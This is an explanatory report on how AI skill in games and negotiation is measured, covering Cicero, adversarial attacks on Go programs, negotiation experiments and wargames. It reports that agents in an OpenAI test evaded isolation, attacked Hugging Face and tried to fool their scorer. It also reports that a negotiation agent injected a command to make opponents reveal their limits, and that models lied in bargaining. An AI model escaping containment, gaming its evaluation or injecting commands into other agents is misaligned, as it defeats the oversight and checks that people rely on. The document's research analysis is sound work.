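AI progress has also beaten expectations outside tests, though by much smaller margins than in mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. At the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, compared with the 4% that most forecasters had expected.

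There appears to be no dated forecast of when AI would reach a given level in full-press Diplomacy or a similar negotiation game, so we can't say even roughly whether Cicero arrived earlier or later than forecasters expected. Forecasters could have been asked when an AI would finish in the top 10% of an online league, which would have had a clear answer.

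## What does a "human-level" result in a game measure?

A score in a game shows how often a system beat particular opponents under particular rules. The result is "human-level" only if the system played enough games against suitable human opponents under fair conditions. To be evidence of strategic skill, the result must also come from a game that tests that skill.

### From a score to an ability

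A test has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models. For that study, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

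One example Bean and colleagues give is GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems on which GPT-4 scored 92%. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they object to extending the results from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill was missing.

Cicero's league average of 25.8% can be overinterpreted in the same way. It is direct evidence of skill at short online games of Diplomacy, but weaker evidence of negotiating skill, because good tactics also win points, and weaker still of strategic skill in general. If strategic skill were general, systems that do well at one strategy game would tend to do well at others, but the language models' rankings in chess and poker hardly agreed.

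### The opponents and the conditions

The results in earlier sections came from very different groups of people.

| Result | Human opponents | Knew they faced a program? | Amount of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, poker | Four professionals who specialised in the two-player game | Yes | 120,000 hands |
| DeepNash, Stratego website | Players on a site that most strong players had left | No | 50 games |
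| DeepNash, 2023 world championship | Tournament players | Yes | 28 games |
| Cicero, Diplomacy | 82 people in an online league | No | 40 games |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | A four-time world champion | Yes | 20 games |
| GPT-5.2, poker | None | – | 20,000 hands against each model |

The choice of people matters a great deal, since DeepNash did much better on the website than against the highest-ranked players at the championship.

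Cicero's opponents were also a mixed group. In the scores Bakhtin and colleagues published, 18 people played at least five games each and filled 129 of the 240 human seats. They averaged 14.4%, almost exactly an even share. The other 64 people averaged 10.0%, and 13 of the 37 who played only once scored nothing. Cicero beat the regulars by a clear margin, but occasional players pulled down the 12.4% human average that Meta used for comparison. The league result does not show how Cicero would do if all its opponents were champions.

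The conditions of a match can favour either the person or the program. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways in which the two can be unequal: what they can see, what actions they can take, experience, stored knowledge, computing power, emotions and common sense. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional *StarCraft II* players in private matches when it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from players. DeepMind then made it move a camera around the map as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the two. A single match can't prove that the camera made the difference, but it shows why the private wins needed a second test.

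Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. This is true, but that standard is stricter than necessary for most purposes. A program's speed counts as part of its skill if the question is whether it would beat people in practice, but a test of whether it understands the game better than they do should remove as much of that advantage as possible.

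In the league's five-minute turns, a person had to read and type in up to six conversations one at a time, while Cicero ran them on separate machines. Cicero also received the record of the conversation each time it wrote, so it did not have to remember who had promised what. The text-only format hid the fact that it had no face or voice. In 17 of the games for which Bakhtin and colleagues give counts, Cicero sent about as many messages as it received, so it did not simply flood its opponents with messages.

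Secrecy could also have helped Cicero, because people can't adapt to a machine they don't know is there. But it cannot explain all of Cicero's success, since Cicero won 20 of the 24 later games in which people knew a computer was playing.

Many benchmark reports say even less about the people they compare models with. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that flaws in language benchmarks often favoured systems over people. It concluded that there was no real evidence that systems were superhuman or that people were still better.

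### A confidence interval for Cicero

Bakhtin and colleagues give no margin of error for Cicero's league average, but their simulated games allow an estimate. In one set of 280 games, a version of Cicero happened to average the same 25.8%, with an error of ±1.5 percentage points. Suppose that this is one standard error, the typical error in an average due to luck. A standard error equals the typical variation between single games, *σ*, divided by the square root of the number of games. So

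*σ* = 1.5 × √280 ≈ 25 points

Over the 40 league games, the standard error is then

25 / √40 ≈ 4 points

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average:

25.8 ± 1.96 × 4 ≈ 18% to 34%

Bakhtin and colleagues do not say what their ± means. If it were already a 95% interval, *σ* would be about 13 points and the league interval would narrow to 22–30%. The larger *σ* is more plausible, because scores for people who played only once varied by about 16 points, even though their average was much lower than Cicero's.

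Both intervals lie well above the even share of 14.3%, so luck is a poor explanation for Cicero's success. Its exact rank is much less certain. The only regular who finished above it averaged 35.1%, but over 11 games. If that person's scores varied as much as Cicero's, the 9-point gap would have a standard error of about 8.5, so the games do not show which was better. Another regular finished only 1.3 points below Cicero after six games.

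An interval half as wide would have taken 160 games. The calculation treats the games as independent, although two people each faced Cicero 11 times. It also accounts only for chance variation in the game results, so its margin of error doesn't apply to a different league or a slower format.

Researchers often have far fewer results. In *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), each of 13 models played each video game only three times because the runs were expensive. With three results, a standard 95% interval extends about 2.5 sample standard deviations on either side of the average. Three runs per model may be enough to show that a harness helps if all 13 models score higher with it, but rarely enough to rank two similar models.

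### How much of the play comes from the model?

A harness can change what a game measures. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Game Arena chess competition came from illegal moves. Its chess rating therefore largely measured whether it could follow the rules.

Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program to check its own moves, then revise it using the game's feedback on illegal moves until the program stopped making mistakes. The finished programs prevented every illegal move in tests on 145 text-based games. With this help, Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro across 16 two-player games, while Pro won 38.2%. Pro had no such checker, so the result does not show that Flash was the better strategist.

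In another experiment, the model wrote programs that chose every move without help from a language model. Across 16 one-player games, the programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. The score measures how well the model can write and improve a game-playing program, and is only weak evidence of how the model would handle a new position by itself.

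The problem is greater in video games, where a model also has to interpret the screen. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), 60% of runs beat random play without a harness, compared with 86.7% when a harness described the screen in text and kept a memory of earlier moves.

A better harness does not always raise a model's score. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models build harnesses for the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, then swapped some of the harnesses between models. Harnesses built by the model Sol did not raise the scores of two other models, Terra and Luna, so those two models' own play was limiting their scores. Even Sol scored close to the minimum with Sonnet's harnesses, so those harnesses were the problem.

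Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting error doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. The simplest precaution when claiming human-level play is to name the whole system. Cicero's language model, planner and filters together did well in the league, and the language model alone might have done badly.

### Talk and tactics in a single score

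A player's score in Diplomacy depends on both their messages and their moves. Bakhtin and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in simulated games by changing how one copy of Cicero talked to six programs that imitated human players.

| Version of Cicero | Average score against six imitators |
|---|---|
| Silent | 13.7% |
| Standard | 32.0% |
| Standard, without the filters for nonsense | 35.8% |
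| About four times as many messages | 50.4% |

This is weaker evidence that Cicero won by talking than it first appears, because removing the filters did no harm, which suggests that the content of the messages mattered little. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people in the training games sent many friendly messages to players they were cooperating with. The imitators therefore responded to many messages with friendly moves, whatever the messages said. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, which is within the margin of error.

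The league games offer a more realistic comparison. Bakhtin and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before any conversation. They counted how often Cicero and another player supported each other's moves and the supported move took place. Conversation helped Cicero coordinate, raising this count from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, but human players reached 3.5. The count does not show how many points the extra coordination was worth.

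### The blind spot in superhuman Go programs

An average score can also hide a weakness that an opponent could learn to exploit. The clearest example is from Go, where two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The training took no more than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

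Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attack worked when KataGo did not search ahead, and a simple rule stopped it. They then trained another attacker against the corrected version. This attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

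The second attacker won 97% of its games against a KataGo that simulated 4,096 continuations per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo simulated ten million. Yet the attacker played Go so badly that it lost to amateurs. A single ranking of skill cannot describe these results, because KataGo could beat professionals but usually lost to a program that amateurs could beat.

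People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the same trick to beat several other leading Go programs.

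KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other defences, training a different attacker for each row below.

| Defence | Continuations simulated per move | Attacker's wins |
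|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defended program simulated 4,096 continuations instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, but a new attacker could find another version of the ring that the program did not recognise as a danger, although people easily could. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself is unlikely to explore strategies that it never uses.

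Similar problems have turned up in other games. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that a chess engine could give opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. In the video game *Dota 2*, OpenAI's program won 99.4% of its competitive games when it played the public for four days, but Canaan and colleagues note that one team beat it ten times in a row. If that team had only the average 0.6% chance of winning each game, the probability of ten straight wins would be

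0.006<sup>10</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>−23</sup>

The team must have been much better than the average opponent, or found a way to beat the program repeatedly.

KataGo is still superhuman in ordinary play. But outside a tournament, an opponent who cares about the result will look for the plan that works best against a particular player, and can reuse it if that player does not learn. Claims of strategic skill are therefore stronger when opponents have had time and a reason to look for weaknesses. Pim Niemeijer, the Stratego champion, had both against Ataraxos. Cicero's league opponents did not know about the program, so they could not prepare for it.

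### Published games and live opponents

Language models may also have read about a game before they play it. This contamination is easiest to find in games with a fixed story. *lmgame-Bench* includes *Ace Attorney*, in which the player is a lawyer who looks for contradictions in witnesses' statements. Fans have published transcripts of the whole game online. Models whose answers were closer to the transcripts tended to score higher, which suggests they were partly recalling the story. After the researchers disguised names, reworded the text and required the models to reason, this correlation disappeared, and the ranking followed the quality of the models' reasoning.

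In chess and Diplomacy, the likely sources are records of old games and strategy guides. People study these too, so it is fair for a model to learn from them, but it affects what a good result means. A model that plays a standard opening well may be repeating advice, so its play in unfamiliar positions is better evidence that it can work out a plan. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test material private and checking whether models have already seen the rest. They note that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K.

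Defenders of games as tests reply that a live opponent soon takes the game beyond anything a model could have memorised. Even if each chess player had only three sensible moves per turn, ten moves by each side could produce

3<sup>20</sup> ≈ 3.5 billion

different sequences. The researchers behind *lmgame-Bench* make a similar argument about *Tetris* and *2048*, which have so many possible positions that overlap with training data should be negligible. This is a good reply to the worry about memorised answers, but general habits and advice can still carry over from old games to new positions.

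Live games also do not saturate as fixed tests do. An Olympiad paper can't show which model is best once several get full marks, but two strong players can always play each other again, and the opposition improves as the models do. But the standard changes with the players, so a model can win more often because it has improved or because its new opponents are worse. Measuring progress over several years therefore requires keeping some old opponents playable, which DeepMind did not do with DeepNash.

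## Does skill in games carry over to bargaining and strategy outside them?

Language models released since 2025 bargain well in realistic exercises, and one of them got better prices than trained business students. Their success may come from general ability or from the advice in their prompts, so it doesn't prove that skill carries over from games. The evidence is much stronger for haggling over a price than for longer or less structured contests.

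Real negotiations lack much of what makes a game easy to score. A job applicant has no table showing how many points a shorter commute is worth. Either side can raise new issues, call in a lawyer, or walk away and deal with somebody else. A Diplomacy player who breaks a promise risks losing one game, but a supplier who does so may lose customers for years, and a house seller who lies about a leaking roof may face a lawsuit. Experiments have included some of these real-world conditions, but not all of them at once.

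### Business students against GPT-5

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. They bargained by text for up to six rounds. In the first exercise, a student sold a property to GPT-5, with only the price to negotiate. Each side had a private limit, and the gap between the two limits was the gain to be divided. In 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the gain. In half of these deals, it had a harness that prompted it to track the other side's wishes and plan its next move. With or without the harness, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students.

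The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with seven issues, including salary and start date. Both sides can gain by giving way on the issues that matter less to them. GPT-5 always had the planning harness, and the students had just been taught how to handle this kind of case. In 40 completed deals, the students took 53.8% of the gain, a lead that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.27).

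GPT-5's clear advantage at haggling therefore did not extend to a negotiation with more issues, although the extra teaching may explain why. Part of GPT-5's 60.3% in the property sale could come from an advantage in being the buyer, because the students always played the seller and no two students played this exercise against each other.

In a third exercise, also about a job offer, Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of students with pairs of identical models. The 23 student pairs averaged 0.874 on a scaled measure of the two sides' joint gain, compared with 0.960 for the GPT-5 pairs and 0.800 for the Claude Opus 4.5 pairs. Negotiating with a copy of itself gave each model an advantage over the students in guessing what its partner wanted, so GPT-5's higher score doesn't show that it would find better deals with a person.

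When the models negotiated with one another, some lied far more than others. Without the planning harness, the lie rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11.3% for Grok 4. Lying was more common when price was the only issue. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 50.4% in the price-only exercise and 23.3% in the others. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator who can argue only about price relies more on claims nobody can check, such as a rival offer.

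Models that lied more than their opponents got slightly more of the gain, and models with better reputations got less. These were single encounters, so a liar did not have to face the same partner again. Outside the exercise, a liar could lose more from a poor reputation than they gained from the lie.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, people adapted smoothly to the situation and inferred the other side's position, while the four language models started at the extremes of the possible range and adjusted little for who had more bargaining power. A model that bargains this way can get a good average price and still miss an unusual opportunity.

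### Hard bargaining and friendliness

Tests between models can show which tactics work, because researchers can run thousands of negotiations. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five models buy and sell 600 products. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, for a total of

5 × 5 × 600 = 15,000 negotiations

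The seller had a secret minimum price *s* and the buyer a secret maximum *b*. If they agreed on a price *p*, the seller's share of the gain was

(*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*)

and the buyer got the rest. If the seller would accept $60 and the buyer would pay $100, a price of $85 gives the seller 25/40, or 62.5%.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Share as buyer, counting failed talks as zero | Share as seller, counting failed talks as zero |
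|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 opened with an asking price about three times its minimum (roughly $182 in the example), while the other sellers asked for about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller and reached a deal in 95.6% of the negotiations where one was possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest of the buyers but still reached the fewest deals and got the worst prices.

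In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so both sides should have walked away, and most did. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. The instructions had forbidden such deals, so pressure from o3 apparently made weaker sellers fail to keep to their own limits.

The instructions also advised every model to open aggressively and make smaller concessions over time, so the results partly measure how well each model applied human-written advice. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026) reports that Yale publicised an analysis of this size in December 2026. This is almost certainly the same study, which tested models from 2025, so it doesn't show which current model bargains best.

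*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that varied the advice instead. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for AI agents, which held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and separately for dominance, such as firmness and pressing one's own interests, so the same instructions could score high on both.

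Warmth paid overall because warm agents reached more deals. Once a deal was reached, however, they earned fewer points than colder agents in the negotiations over rent and employment. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and earns 50 points from each, while a cold one reaches a deal 70% of the time and earns 55:

0.9 × 50 = 45 points on average, against 0.7 × 55 = 38.5

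Dominant agents claimed more of the gain when price was the only issue, but their conversations ran longer, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign warmth at random. People who asked for a friendly agent may also have written better instructions in other ways, so warmth may not have caused all of the difference. The tournament also had no repeated encounters, where friendliness might earn more trust or invite more exploitation.

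One of the best agents at claiming value used a trick that would probably have failed with people. It inserted a command that made its opponents reveal what they were willing to offer, then pushed them towards those terms. Like the fake administrator's command in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment, this trick exploits a weakness of language models. Opponents' ratings also put the agent in the bottom 12% for satisfaction. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations used a method people could copy. It prepared by working out its own priorities, the other side's likely priorities and the point at which it should walk away.

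### Agents in real markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiators on goods that people owned and wanted to sell. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Each received a $100 budget and an agent that traded without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

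Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market with the same people and items. In two of the four markets, it assigned each person at random to either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus made about two more deals per person. Across items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the median item cost $12. In one example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

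The people whom Haiku represented did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as Opus users rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If the model made no difference to preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its sales or prices. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. In the MIT tournament, the kind of instructions an agent received did affect its results. This may be because the tournament's participants spent days refining detailed strategies, while Anthropic's gave their preferences in an interview of less than ten minutes. Anthropic's experiment also had only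 69 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller cost for buyers with weaker agents, who paid about 2% more in simulated retail sales. It also describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone on a budget of $500. The agent had talked the seller down from about $1,000, so it had done well by the usual measure, the size of the discount.

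The iPhone buyer had stated a limit, but in many real negotiations the agent also has to work out what its user wants. A board game cannot test this, because the rules set every player's goal. One agent in *Project Deal* bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic studied the problem in *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees at six offices exchanged books. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent could tell which of two books its user would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well with what they knew, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users.

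These markets show that AI agents can strike deals for real goods and that a better model gets better prices. They are a weaker test of bargaining with people, because versions of Claude negotiated both sides of every deal. The people they represented were also colleagues selling cheap items, so they had little reason to cheat one another and would soon have heard about any cheating.

### Does practice carry over?

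A direct test of transfer would train one copy of a model on a game, leave another copy untrained, and then have both bargain in a setting neither had practised. Bergemann and colleagues came close to this design when they trained two small open-weight models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to haggle.

Bergemann and colleagues first trained the models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but made them reach fewer deals. The models then practised against GPT-4.1 and were rewarded for good results. They reached more deals again but lost some of the increase in their share. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

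After the imitation training, the models' share of the gain depended less on whether an item was cheap or expensive, even against opponents they had not met in training. This suggests that they had learned to scale their offers to an item's value instead of memorising prices. The transfer is useful, but it was only to new opponents in the same game. The experiment did not test whether learning to haggle would make a model better at job negotiations or Diplomacy.

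Some indirect evidence comes from models that did well in several settings. o3 led the Yale study, was one of the two best models in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy test, and came second at poker in Game Arena. These results may reflect a link between skill at these games and bargaining, but o3 was also among the strongest reasoning models of its time, and better reasoning could have helped it in all three settings without any skill passing from one to another. That explanation is plausible because, in Huan and colleagues' experiment, rewards for correct mathematics also improved other abilities.

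If general reasoning produces success both in games and in bargaining outside them, a stronger model should usually negotiate better whether or not it has practised games. If practice matters more, a specialised system such as Cicero would need new training for each kind of negotiation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents pursued a strategy that nobody had assigned them. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through shared software and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data.

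Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed because of flaws in the test. They set out to fool the automated program they expected to score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

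The agents divided the work without a person organising them. One agent became a coordinator and assigned others to several lines of research, and many of those agents delegated parts of their work in turn. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to the coordinator. The agents agreed on signals for claiming a task or stopping an experiment. Some joined experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. METR judges that the group reached several goals that a similar agent probably could not have reached alone, even with much more time.

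This is stronger evidence of spontaneous coordination than a team win in *Blood on the Clocktower*, where players are assigned to a side and told to cooperate. But the coordination may not carry over to mixed groups, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to understand and trust one another. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. Even so, they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

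The agents also misjudged their opponent. They had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not switched on, and by 13 July they had found no general way to do so. Their belief was reasonable, since they based it on the published description of the test, but it shows that agents can coordinate well and still be wrong about the other side.

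The incident is weaker evidence about planning against alert people. About 7% of the records METR examined contained actions that agents had disguised, but these were small trials. When agents explained why they wanted to alter their records, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not a human investigator. METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so its report cannot show whether the agents outwitted attentive defenders or met little resistance. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

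METR's account of the agents' cleverness is also uncertain. The records were too long for three investigators to read in six days on site, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse them. METR warns that these other agents sometimes made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were.

### Why AI players escalate in wargames

Wargames try to reproduce strategic decisions that researchers cannot safely test in reality. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, AI models escalated simulated conflicts, and the researcher Kenneth Payne later found that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of simulated crises. A small experiment in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the game's design may explain much of this escalation.

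League and Dawson had AI players control two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had more tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

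In the first two versions, unlike in Payne's simulations, the players had no stated goal and could describe any move instead of choosing from a menu.

| | Players describe their own moves | Players choose from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war | In neither experiment |
| Stated goal | League and Dawson's third version: nuclear use | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations |

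League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. That is enough to suggest a real difference from Payne's results. If the chance of nuclear use were 95% in every run, three runs in a row without it would have a probability of

0.05<sup>3</sup> = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

But a few runs cannot establish the cause. The stated goal seems to matter, since adding it changed the outcome, but the menu may also encourage escalation by listing nuclear strikes among the normal options. Testing the combination missing from the table, and running all four combinations many times, would help separate the two effects. Models may also learn to escalate from a large body of writing about deterrence and nuclear war, an explanation League and Dawson attribute to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie. Testing that would require comparing models with different training data.

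Human wargames are also hard to use as a standard of comparison. League and Dawson point out that players' backgrounds and moods vary and that most games are too small to control for this. Games also push people to act, whereas a government in a real crisis may do best by waiting. A model that launches a nuclear attack after being told to win a dispute may be following its instructions too literally, and the same model might be cautious when advising a government that mainly wants to avoid war.
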